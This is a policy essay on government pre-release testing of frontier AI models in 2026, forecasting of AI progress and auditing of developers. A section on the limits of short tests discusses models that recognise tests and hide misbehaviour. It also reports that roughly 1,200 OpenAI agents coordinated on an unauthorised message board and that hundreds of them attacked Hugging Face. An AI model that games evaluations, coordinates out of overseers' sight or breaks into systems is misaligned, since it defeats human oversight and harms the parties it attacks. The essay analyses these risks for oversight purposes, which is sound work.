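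Governments usually have little time to test a model before release. An American executive order of June 2026 gives the government up to 30 days with a model. If officials spend three days setting up secure access, two weeks testing and a week analysing the results, six days remain for the developer to fix any problem and for the testers to check the fix. If the developer supplies an improved version on day 15, the testers must either repeat much of their work or report on a version that will not be released.

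Governments choose tests based on the dangers they are worried about. UK AISI tests for several kinds of danger. The American order covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at breaking into computers would fall outside it. CAISI could still test that model under its own agreements.

Afterwards, the testers give their findings to the developer, which can correct weaknesses before launch. Specialists from other US agencies can take part in CAISI's evaluations and comment through a taskforce it runs. CAISI cannot order a company to change or delay a model, because its agreements provide only for voluntary improvements.

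The public may learn nothing from these tests. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency.

### The American system in 2026

The Trump administration had opposed most safety rules for AI, but it shifted its position after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April. The Decoder's *White House briefed Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI on plans* reported that within weeks the White House was considering a formal government review of new models, with British testing as a template. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described CAISI's new agreements in May as part of a sharp change of approach.

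On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop classified tests of models' hacking ability and design a voluntary framework for early access to models. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Under *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), a participating developer can give the government a covered model up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners". These partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, get the model before the public does, and the government helps choose them. The 30 days end when the partners get access, so the public may wait longer than that.

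The order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licensing. Ten days later, however, the government showed that it could compel a developer to act. On 12 June the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, sent Anthropic a directive about its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Within ninety minutes Anthropic had suspended public access to both worldwide. According to *Complaint* (2026), which the nonprofit Protect Democracy filed in a later lawsuit, the bureau relied on an export-control power that no one had used before on access to an AI model. A small group of partners chosen by the government regained access to Mythos 5 first. The bureau lifted its controls on 30 June, and both models were available again on 1 July.

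Both models were already on the market when the government acted, so its action hurt customers as well as Anthropic. De Mooy (2026) points out in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that universities, health systems and banks learned the government could cut off an important supplier without warning. A review before release would at least have spared customers this disruption.

The government approached OpenAI earlier in the process. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that two White House offices wanted the company to offer GPT-5.6 only to a small set of approved partners at first. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI complied, then released the model more widely on 9 July. It had agreed while Anthropic's models were still under export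 controls, so its cooperation is weak evidence that the process was voluntary.

Officials finished the framework by their deadline of 1 August. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August the White House discussed the framework with a group of large companies and told them it would not be published. One official had already conceded that the framework was unclassified but added, "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

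People at the meeting also learned that the government would review only closed models, according to GigaLaw's *White House to Exclude Review of Some AI Models for Security Risks*. TechCentral.ie suggests that the aim was to help American companies compete with China, whose developers release many open models. But early testing matters most for open models, because nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded, whereas Anthropic could withdraw a closed model in ninety minutes.

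### The lawsuit over the framework

Protect Democracy requested the framework from four agencies under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued them on 1 September. It argued that the records would go out of date within weeks, because companies kept releasing new models and the secret rules applied to each one. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that the government's first response ran to 132 pages but revealed very little.

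In mid-September Protect Democracy narrowed its request to the framework's text, the names of the trusted partners, the legal basis for the scheme, and the terms for companies that join GOLD EAGLE, a government clearinghouse for software flaws. On 30 October the government replied that it had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and would withhold all of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the index that came with this refusal. The framework takes up seven pages. Another seven are a draft executive order from May, the record the government cited on its legal authority. The remaining 46 pages are 28 messages in which the government told AI companies which partners it had approved for early access to a model.

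The messages in this index run from 25 June to 17 September, so officials were choosing who got early access more than a month before they had finished the selection rules.

The government withheld the framework partly on national security grounds. That exemption protects only properly classified information, which is hard to reconcile with the official's comment in August. Officials may have classified the document later, or decided that it reveals too much about the secret tests. The government also cited a 2015 law on sharing information about cyber threats, the confidentiality of internal deliberations and, for the messages about partners, commercial secrecy. A judge can read the records in private to check such claims, but Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on them by early November. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that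 the government refused despite an agreement between the two sides in September.

### British access

UK AISI depends on companies that answer to another government. In late September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from the British testers. It wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners, according to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) gives a blunter reason, "Because they're American companies".

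Anthropic then restricted the institute's access to Claude Mythos 5.1. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the second time within a month that the company had not submitted a model for British testing. The American request may therefore not fully explain the problem.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its decision. According to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026), the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied behind the scenes for the reversal. The evidence for the reversal is weaker than the evidence for the export-control order, because the White House and the two companies had not answered Reuters' questions when The Straits Times published *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

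| | CAISI's agreements | Review under the June order | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | Voluntary agreements with five developers | Voluntary framework, unpublished | Voluntary sharing by developers |
| Main subjects | Dangers to national security | Hacking | Hacking, biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards, influence on people |
| What the public gets | Some reports, though officials reportedly told CAISI in June to stop | No duty to publish | Overviews and some reports on particular models |

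The reported instruction to CAISI, which De Mooy mentions, cannot have covered every assessment, since CAISI and UK AISI published their joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July. Officials may have been more willing to publish the weaknesses of a foreign model than those of American models.

It may be reasonable to let the United States test first, because a model that can find unknown flaws in government software is dangerous to share, and every extra organisation that holds it is another place it could be stolen from. But British hospitals and ministries use much of the same software and need time to repair it too. A second team also finds problems that the first one misses. If each team independently had a 60% chance of spotting a particular weakness, at least one would spot it 84% of the time (1 − 0.4²). The real gain is probably smaller because the two institutes share methods.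 Still, if the British team waits until the Americans have finished, its findings may arrive too late to affect the release.

A government that wants secure access to models needs its own legal powers, such as those the AI Act gives the European Commission. However, the Commission's powers are clearest once a model is on the European market.

### Who learns what

Testing before release can narrow the information gap for a few officials and leave it almost unchanged for everybody else.

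| Group | What it can learn under the American system |
|---|---|
| Reviewing agencies | Test results, the secret threshold, and the abilities of models without safeguards |
| Large developers of closed models | The framework's rules and the government's findings about their own models |
| Trusted partners | What the model can do, before the public gets it |
| Smaller and open-source developers | Very little, because officials mostly left them out of the briefings |
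| Congress | The order's text; it had not seen the framework by September, according to Protect Democracy |
| Allies | Published material, plus their own tests when companies share models |
| The public | The order's text and general statements by officials |

This lack of information already affects decisions outside the executive branch. In September Congress had to consider extending the legal protections that companies rely on when they share information through GOLD EAGLE. Protect Democracy complained that legislators had to decide without knowing who took part or on what terms. A legislature that wanted to make testing compulsory would have a similar problem, because it could not tell whether voluntary testing was working.

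### The case for secrecy

Some of this information should stay secret. If the NSA published its test questions, developers could train models on them, and the scores would mean less. The questions might also show foreign governments which software flaws the NSA knows about. A report that a model can break into a certain kind of hospital system would help criminals until the hospitals had fixed the weakness.

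Secrecy also encourages companies to be candid. A developer takes a risk when it hands over a model without safeguards or explains how it trained one, and it will offer less if rivals might read the results. The government says its lists of trusted partners come from confidential customer lists, which companies have an ordinary commercial reason to protect.

These arguments are much weaker when applied to the rules of the process. De Mooy compares the framework with export controls on encryption. For decades the government published the key lengths that triggered a review, so companies knew their obligations, but kept its assessment methods classified. It could likewise announce which kinds of hacking ability make a model "covered", how long a review may last, and how a developer can appeal. Protect Democracy says it wants the framework's text, the names of the participants and the criteria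 for access, not the classified tests.

De Mooy would also have the government publish yearly figures on how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided. If the review deadline passed, the developer could release the model unless officials invoked a specific legal power to stop it. Such a deadline protects companies from endless delay, but if the agencies are short of staff, a dangerous model could be released because nobody had finished testing it. The Trump administration has cut CISA's staff by a third, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute.

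### The case against secrecy

A secret review has no outside check on its mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the NSA's director both helps set the threshold for a covered model and decides which models meet it. If the threshold is too high, the NSA may miss a dangerous model, and no independent expert will be able to notice. The federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models while cleared agencies make the final decision. These centres have secure buildings and take no money from AI developers. But they work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be better at catching technical errors than at resisting political pressure.

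Secrecy also gives large companies an advantage. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials generally excluded smaller and open-source developers from discussions of the framework. According to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026), there was concern within the industry that companies that know little about the review may not volunteer for it. The government would then miss some of the models it most needs to see. However, the exemption for open models spares some small developers from delays, which partly offsets the large companies' advantage.

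The choice of trusted partners may affect competition even more. De Mooy says that about 100 organisations had early access by August, and nobody outside the process knew how the government had picked them. A bank that receives a powerful hacking model two weeks before its rivals can repair its systems two weeks sooner. The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to publish criteria based on what an organisation does, such as running a power grid, so that others can apply and challenge a refusal.

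The most serious danger is that officials could use the review to reward friends and punish critics. A White House official denied to CNBC that the government approves releases at all, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*. In practice, though, officials can get a company to accept a delay without threatening it, because the company has to consider what happened to Anthropic. Suppose a two-week delay would cost the company $100 million and a sudden shutdown would cost it $1 billion. It should accept the delay if refusing would raise the chance of a shutdown by more than ten percentage points.

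Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) accuses the administration of having already retaliated against AI companies that set limits on how it could use their technology. That does not prove that the June withdrawal was political, since Mythos 5 had advanced hacking abilities that could have justified caution. But the government has not published the evidence behind its order, so outsiders cannot tell whether it was a sound security decision, favouritism or revenge. This secrecy would also harm an honest government, which could not show that it had treated a company fairly.

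In September more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) warns that a lack of accountability would probably reduce public trust in the government.

### What a short test misses

A test just before release is too late to address risks from internal use. Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview 42 days before the company announced it and gave it to partners. If the government had received the model 30 days before the announcement, staff would already have been using it for 12 days. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during OpenAI's own testing, so a review at release could not have prevented it.

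The results also apply only to the version the government tested. Later changes may add abilities without triggering a new review, particularly if the rules count only the computing power used in the original training run. CAISI's agreements allow it to test models again after release, which helps if developers tell it about important changes.

Many copies of a model working together may do things that a single copy does not. According to the summary of METR's investigation in Protect Democracy's complaint, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board before the Hugging Face attack, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Testers who gave one agent one task at a time could easily have missed this behaviour.

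Rare behaviour is hard to find in a short test. If a model does something harmful once in every 10,000 tasks, testers who run 2,000 tasks have only an 18% chance of seeing it (1 − 0.9999^2000). If customers give the model a million tasks a day, it will do the harmful thing about 100 times a day.

More testing of the same kind may not help if a model can recognise tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of real tasks but never when it realises that someone is testing it. If it recognised none of 200 tests, it would misbehave in about ten. If it had a 90% chance of recognising each test, it would misbehave in only one on average, and there would be a 37% chance that the testers saw no misbehaviour and might report that the model is safe.

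A model's ability to recognise a test affects some findings more than others. A model that breaks into a simulated network has shown that it can do so, whether or not it recognised the test. A failure tells testers less, because the model may have held back or they may have used it badly. Good behaviour is the weakest evidence, because a well-behaved model and one that is hiding its aims could produce the same results.

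Testers can make their tasks look more like real work, but records of how a model behaves in ordinary use are also valuable. Monitoring ordinary use led OpenAI to pause a model in July, and a government would need access to the company's records to find such cases itself. Six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump in September (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), and its outside audits might provide some of that access.

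## Forecasting what developers will build next

Tests cover only models that already exist, and some preparations take longer than a new ability takes to spread. Suppose hospitals need 12 months to secure their software against a new kind of AI hacking. If a developer keeps the new ability private for six weeks, as with Mythos Preview, and downloadable models match it four months after that, criminals could download it about five and a half months after the developer's staff first use it. To be ready by then, the hospitals would need to start more than six months before the developer had the model. No company report could give them that much notice, so somebody has to estimate when the ability will arrive.

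Forecasters can extend a measured trend, ask experts, run contests, model the effect of AI on AI research, or write scenarios. Each method depends on a different assumption.

### Extending a trend

Trend extrapolation assumes that whatever drove recent progress will continue at the same rate. A forecaster picks an indicator, fits a line to past results and extends it. The scatter of past results around the line gives a rough margin of error.

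METR's time horizons provide an example. METR estimates that Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late November 2025, could complete 320-minute tasks about half the time. A forecaster might ask when a model will do the same with tasks that take a 40-hour working week, which is 7.5 times as long, or about 2.9 doublings.

| Doubling time | Years it covers | Forecast for 40-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
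| 196 days | Since 2019 | June 2027 |
| 131 days | Since 2023 | December 2026 |
| 89 days | Since 2024 | August 2026 |

All three doubling times come from METR's data, but the dates differ by ten months because the forecaster has to choose how much history to use. The dates also depend on the starting point. If the true figure for Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times lower, an error ErnestScribbler found plausible in a reanalysis, the middle forecast moves about five months later. It is also hard to check whether the August forecast came true, because METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol in June ranged from 11 to more than 270 hours.

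Epoch AI's capability index allows a cleaner check of whether progress has sped up again. Epoch's newsletter of 11 November 2026 put Claude Fable 5.2 at 174, six points above the trend line. The trend line rises 14 points a year, so six points is about five months of progress. The score was still just within the line's 90% range, so it is only weak evidence of a speed-up.

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that extrapolation cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau. The think tank RAND published their review in April; AI models drafted most of it, and the researchers checked the facts and citations. Forecasters can look for an approaching plateau by checking the inputs to progress. One estimate in the review, for example, is that developers will use up the supply of high-quality, human-written public text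 between 2026 and 2032. AI-generated text might make up the shortfall, but nobody knows how well.

### Surveys and contests

Forecasting by survey depends on experts being able to turn their knowledge into sound dates and probabilities. In a 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues discuss, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for machines that fully automate human labour. Part of that 69-year gap is reasonable, since employers might adopt such machines slowly. But rewording a question can also move the median by 10 to 15 years. A survey a year earlier had produced a median of 2060 instead of 2047.

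Surveying a panel regularly makes it easier to see how its members change their minds. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes monthly surveys of AI experts, the general public and "superforecasters", who have excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the panel and first repeated one of its earlier questions in the eighth round, according to its report *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

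The panel's medians can hide a lot of disagreement. In 2025, a quarter of the experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem (one of a famous set of hard mathematical problems) by 2040, while another quarter gave it only 30%.

Forecasting contests reward accuracy on questions that have a clear answer and a closing date. They are a good guide to AI's long-term future only if skill at short-term questions carries over to long-term ones, which is doubtful. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 169 superforecasters and subject experts who took part in a 2022 contest. After months of debate, the two groups still disagreed widely about the dangers of AI. They were about equally accurate on 38 questions that had settled by mid-2025, so their short-term records give no reason to prefer either side.

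Contest organisers also have to narrow broad ideas into questions they can settle. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median forecast for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Sarma and colleagues define AGI as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Metaculus's criteria are easier to meet than those in many such definitions, so its date is probably too early for AGI by that definition.

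### Models of AI research automation

Some forecasters model the causes of progress instead of extrapolating from past results. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used several estimates of the human brain's computing power to forecast when developers could afford to match it. Her median date for transformative AI was about 2050. This approach assumes that transformative AI needs roughly as much computing power as the brain, and estimates of the brain's computing power differ by orders of magnitude.

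Tom Davidson added a feedback loop in 2023. In his model, AI takes over some research tasks, which speeds up improvements in chips and algorithms. Those improvements then let AI take over more tasks. The result depends heavily on how easily AI can replace human researchers and how quickly research gets harder.

A simplified version shows why. Suppose a developer takes 12 months to build a new generation of models, and each generation makes the developer's research 1.5 times as fast. If every generation needs the same amount of work, the second takes 8 months and the third 5.3, and five generations take about 31 months instead of the 60 they would take without the speedup. If each generation needs 1.5 times as much work as the last, the two effects cancel out and five generations take 60 months. If each needs twice as much work as the last, five generations take about 116 months.

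The first and last of these cases would call for very different policies, and existing evidence cannot rule out either. Measuring how much research AI does would help, but Sarma and colleagues note that developers may need more automation just to maintain the current pace. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that the expert panel's fourth round included questions about this feedback loop.

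### Scenarios

A scenario describes one possible sequence of events in detail, so that readers can look for decisions they would otherwise miss. Its writers assume that preparing for the paths they describe will also help with the many they leave out. Detail makes a scenario more vivid but less likely to come true as written. If a scenario has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole scenario has about an 11% chance of happening.

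The best-known example is *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. In it, AI takes over AI research and becomes far more capable than people during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario. In July they raised this estimate to about 75%. An event that the scenario places two years after publication would come 37 months after publication at the slower rate and 32 months after at the faster one.

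The two were grading their own work and had to decide how to combine different measures. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gave 75% even in February, though they considered that a worse method. Still, unlike most predictions about AI, the scenario was specific enough for others to repeat the exercise.

### How to score a forecast

The Brier score is a common way to grade a probability. It is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

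(forecast − outcome)²

Lower scores are better. If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it a 20% chance scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64, and one who gave it 70% scores 0.09. If it does not happen, the first forecaster scores 0.04 and the second scores 0.49. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Forecasters get the best (lowest) expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. If a forecaster believes an event has a 70% chance of happening, reporting 70% gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Reporting 90% gives 0.25, and reporting 100% gives 0.30.

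Grading many forecasts together also shows whether a forecaster is well calibrated, meaning that events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. But a forecaster can be well calibrated without distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones. Suppose that 45 of 100 possible events happen. Forecaster A gives every event a 45% chance and is perfectly calibrated. Forecaster B gives 80% to 50 events, of which 40 happen, and 10% to the other 50, of which 5 happen. B is equally well calibrated but has a better average Brier score, 0.125 compared with about 0.25 for A.

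Many AI forecasts are numbers or dates rather than yes-or-no answers. A forecaster can give a range for these and check how often the result falls inside it. About 80% of results should fall inside a forecaster's 80% ranges. If far fewer do, the forecaster is overconfident, and if most of the misses are on the same side, the forecaster is also biased.

### The record since 2025

In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and is a member of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, compared 18 months of forecasts with what had happened (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less, and company leaders had been a little too optimistic. Someone who expected the things company leaders promised within six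 months to take six to 18 months would have done fairly well.

| Subject | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025; 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
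| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| AI solves a major open maths problem | Median AI researcher, December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |
| Large effects on employment and GDP | Most forecasters: none yet | None yet |

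Todd expected faster progress on the first two tests than most of the panel did, but progress was still much faster than he forecast. He also put the chance of AI solving a Millennium problem by December 2027 at 7%, which gives a Brier score of 0.86. The experts who gave 81% by 2040 would score 0.04, although their forecast allowed 12 more years.

Many of Todd's errors had two causes. AI progress had sped up in 2024, but he assumed a pace between the old one and the new one. He also treated a rise from 10% to 12% on a test as comparable to a rise from 2% to 4%, even though the second is a doubling. A score that starts at 2% and doubles every six months reaches 32% in two years, while one that gains two points every six months reaches only 10%.

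Forecasters generally expected progress too late, but it is less certain which group forecasts best. Most of the misses had the same cause, the faster progress since 2024, so they are closer to one large surprise than to six separate ones. Fast progress favors the groups that expect the most, and a slow year could reverse the ranking. Forecasts were also too low earlier. Between 2021 and 2023, the researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of AI test scores and found that experts and superforecasters both expected too little, with one group of superforecasters missing by the most.

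Well-known public predictions have often been too optimistic. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counted one success among the five predictions that had settled by August. The successful prediction was that AI would win a gold medal at the mathematical olympiad, and the failures included one that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Five is a tiny sample, and the site chooses the most prominent claims, which tend to be extreme. The results fit Todd's conclusion that company leaders expected too much, though these errors look larger than the small ones he describes.

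### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems may soon make forecasts much cheaper. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) estimates that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks to answer a question. An office with a good AI forecaster could ask hundreds of questions and repeat them every day.

Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The table gives the bots' average score against the professionals, where zero means the teams did equally well.

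| Season | Bots' score per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a p-value of 0.935 for the last result. If the teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 93.5% of the time. The figures imply a margin of error of roughly six points either way, so one team could still be noticeably better. Professionals also took the top four places when Metaculus ranked people and bots individually. Adding more bots made the bot team worse, and a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

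Other comparisons suggest the same. In 2025 the statistician Nate Silver expected AI to need 10 to 15 years to match top forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future*. In July 2026 the institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that AI systems had probably matched top forecasters on its own benchmark. In August, de Neufville (2026) noted in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that bots held five of the top ten places in Metaculus's summer cup, an open contest.

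In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, Good Judgment objected that the institute's February summary made superforecasters sound more "bullish" about AI than the full survey did. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells forecasts by people, but the Metaculus results are at least consistent with its view that people still have something to add.

Tests on past events are less convincing. *AI forecasting in 2026* warns that many studies claiming AI has beaten superforecasters used questions that had already been settled, and that information about the answers can leak into such tests. The Metaculus contests avoid this problem because nobody knows the answers when the forecasts are due.

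Officials also need conditional forecasts, which Alexander lists as an open challenge for AI. A minister who wants to know whether delaying one company's model would reduce the risk of a cyberattack needs one forecast with the delay and one without it. Only the forecast for the option the minister chooses can be scored against what happens. Comparing past cases can also mislead. If governments delay mainly dangerous models, attacks may be more common after delays even if delays prevent some of them.

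### What outside forecasters cannot see

Sarma and colleagues conclude that no real-time indicators give early warning of rapid AI progress. The best evidence would be company records of how many experiments AI agents run, how often they fail and how much of the code they write, but companies keep these records private, so even skilled outside forecasters can't see them. The review suggests that planners should rethink their slower forecasts if AI automates more than half of AI research, though outsiders couldn't reliably tell when that happened.

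Outside forecasts run late when developers keep models hidden. If a model has an ability for three months before its developer announces it, an outsider who correctly predicts the announcement date will be three months late about when the ability first existed. Forecasting contests settle their questions with public evidence, so their scores do not reflect this error. A forecaster can have an excellent record and still give a government too little warning about models in internal use.

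Secrecy delays the public's knowledge of new abilities. If the delay is steady, a forecaster can correct for it by subtracting an estimate of its length from each date. A changing delay also distorts the apparent speed of progress, which looks slower when the delay grows and faster when it shrinks. Suppose the length of task that internal models can complete doubles every four months, while the delay before release grows from two months to five over a year. Outsiders would see only nine months of progress in that year and would estimate a doubling time of 5.3 months. If the delay instead shrank from five months to two, they would see 15 months of progress and estimate 3.2 months.

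Secrecy about failures has the opposite effect, because a company that abandons a disappointing training run may never mention it, and outsiders may expect a model that isn't coming. Companies also choose which results to announce. Even so, the record since 2025 suggests that the larger problem has been forecasts that put advances too late. Hidden models can explain only a few months of that error, and the median researcher's forecast about mathematics was 28 years too late.

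Sarma and colleagues propose that companies build internal monitoring models that use a common format and could later be shared with regulators. They compare this to quantitative finance, where analysts combine many imperfect signals and constantly update their estimates. A regulator with access to the models could give forecasters in contests an industry average without revealing any one company's figures. But because there are only a few frontier developers, each might be able to infer a good deal about its rivals from the average.

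The review also found weaknesses that better access would not fix. No one has built AGI, so no one has a track record of predicting it. Small teams or individuals built the most influential forecasting models, and other researchers have not systematically tried to reproduce them. Developers can also influence the tests that forecasters use. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions, which became public only when the company announced its o3 model's score. OpenAI's access weakens FrontierMath as a measure of progress, but leaked answers could not have helped AI solve open problems, which had no known solutions.

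Forecasts can change what they predict. Gordon Moore's forecast about computer chips became a target for the industry, and a prediction of rapid AI progress can attract the money that makes it come true. Such a prediction can also prompt rules that slow development. A warning that leads a government to prevent a disaster will look wrong afterwards, so officials should record what they did in response.

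### How governments use forecasts

The OECD has published four scenarios for 2030, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues at its recent pace or accelerates. Governments can use them to check whether a policy would work in each case. A reporting law with a fixed threshold for computing power, for example, might work for years if progress stalled but not if it accelerated. A finance ministry also needs some idea of how likely each scenario is before it can weigh the costs of preparing for them.

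*Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) combines surveys, contests and models with a check for shortages of computing power, data or new methods. It concludes that AGI could plausibly emerge between 2030 and 2040, or earlier. It recommends that the president of the European Commission order a report on preparing for AGI, and does not derive a list of measures from the range. This seems sensible given how wide the range is.

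Governments also use scenarios in exercises. RAND ran a series in 2024 and found that participants' recommendations varied greatly with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had. The US administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 created a research hub to study AI's effects on work and plan for different levels of impact.

Official forecasts need frequent updates. The International AI Safety Report, supported by experts from around 30 countries, came out in January 2025 and was meant to be annual, but two updates had to follow that autumn because AI had advanced too quickly for a yearly schedule.

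### Whether forecasts are good enough to plan on

Sceptics can point to the poor record of past forecasts. In an analysis of 95 predictions about when AI would match people, experts' dates were "indistinguishable from non-expert predictions". Forecasters tended to put AGI 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they made the prediction. Acting on a wrong forecast can also do harm. Sarma and colleagues warn that premature rules could favour large companies over start-ups, hold back open-source development and prevent useful inventions without anyone knowing what was lost.

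The usual reply is that every plan contains a forecast, even if nobody has written it down. In 2025, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said that when the EU negotiated its current budget, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050." Officials had in effect made a forecast about 30 years ahead, and spending followed from it. A government that decides to wait for better evidence is also predicting that it will have time to act when the evidence arrives.

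Governments cannot avoid forecasting, as this reply shows, but any particular forecast may still not deserve trust. Sarma and colleagues rate trends in computing power and the general shift towards earlier predicted dates for AGI as fairly robust signals, and the specific dates as weak ones. Forecasts of test scores and revenue over the next year or two fall somewhere in between, since forecasters have often been wrong about them but can learn from each result.

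How accurate a forecast needs to be depends on the decision a government is making. In the earlier example of hospital software, repairs were worthwhile if the chance of a dangerous model spreading was above 12.5%. The repairs would therefore be worthwhile whether forecasters put that chance at 20% or 70%, but the much smaller difference between 10% and 15% would change the decision. When a decision is that sensitive, officials may do better to look for measures that don't depend on the forecast.

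A vague forecast is hard to improve because nobody can score it. Von der Leyen said the Commission now expected AI to approach human reasoning "already next year", but she gave no test for this. Budget planners could instead estimate the chance that, by December 2027, a released model will complete 40-hour software tasks half the time. If they recorded the estimate and the spending that depended on it, they could see which parts of the budget to reconsider once the outcome was clear.

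## Auditing developers' claims and practices

Many of the figures that forecasters and regulators most want come from developers, and outsiders usually have to take these figures on trust. In an audit, an outside party checks whether a developer's claims are true and its practices meet a standard. Besides testing a model, auditors examine what other models the company runs, what it lets them do, and whether anyone would notice if something went wrong.

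A company may never release some of its models. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model that mainly drove the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was a research prototype that the company did not intend to release.

### Compliance and adequacy

The advocacy group ARI separates two questions for auditors: whether a developer follows its own published safety framework (compliance), and whether that framework is good enough (adequacy). ARI would judge adequacy against minimum federal standards.

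Suppose a company commits in its framework to testing its models' hacking ability every six months, and an auditor finds from its records that it has never missed a test. If the cyber tasks that leading models can complete keep doubling in length every 4.7 months, as UK AISI estimated, they will become about 2.4 times as long between tests. The auditor could reasonably conclude that the company is keeping its commitment, but that the commitment allows too much time between tests.

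ARI would eventually let private auditors check compliance, because they would be comparing a company's conduct with a fixed text. It would always leave judgements of adequacy to the government, since they help decide what the next set of standards should require. A test can show that a model crossed a danger threshold and the developer did nothing about it, but auditors also need to inspect records, which can show that the developer never ran the test.

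Compliance with a safety framework is hard to check if the framework is vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Most of the companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps such as pausing development. A company that promises only to consider a pause can comply by discussing one and then continuing development.

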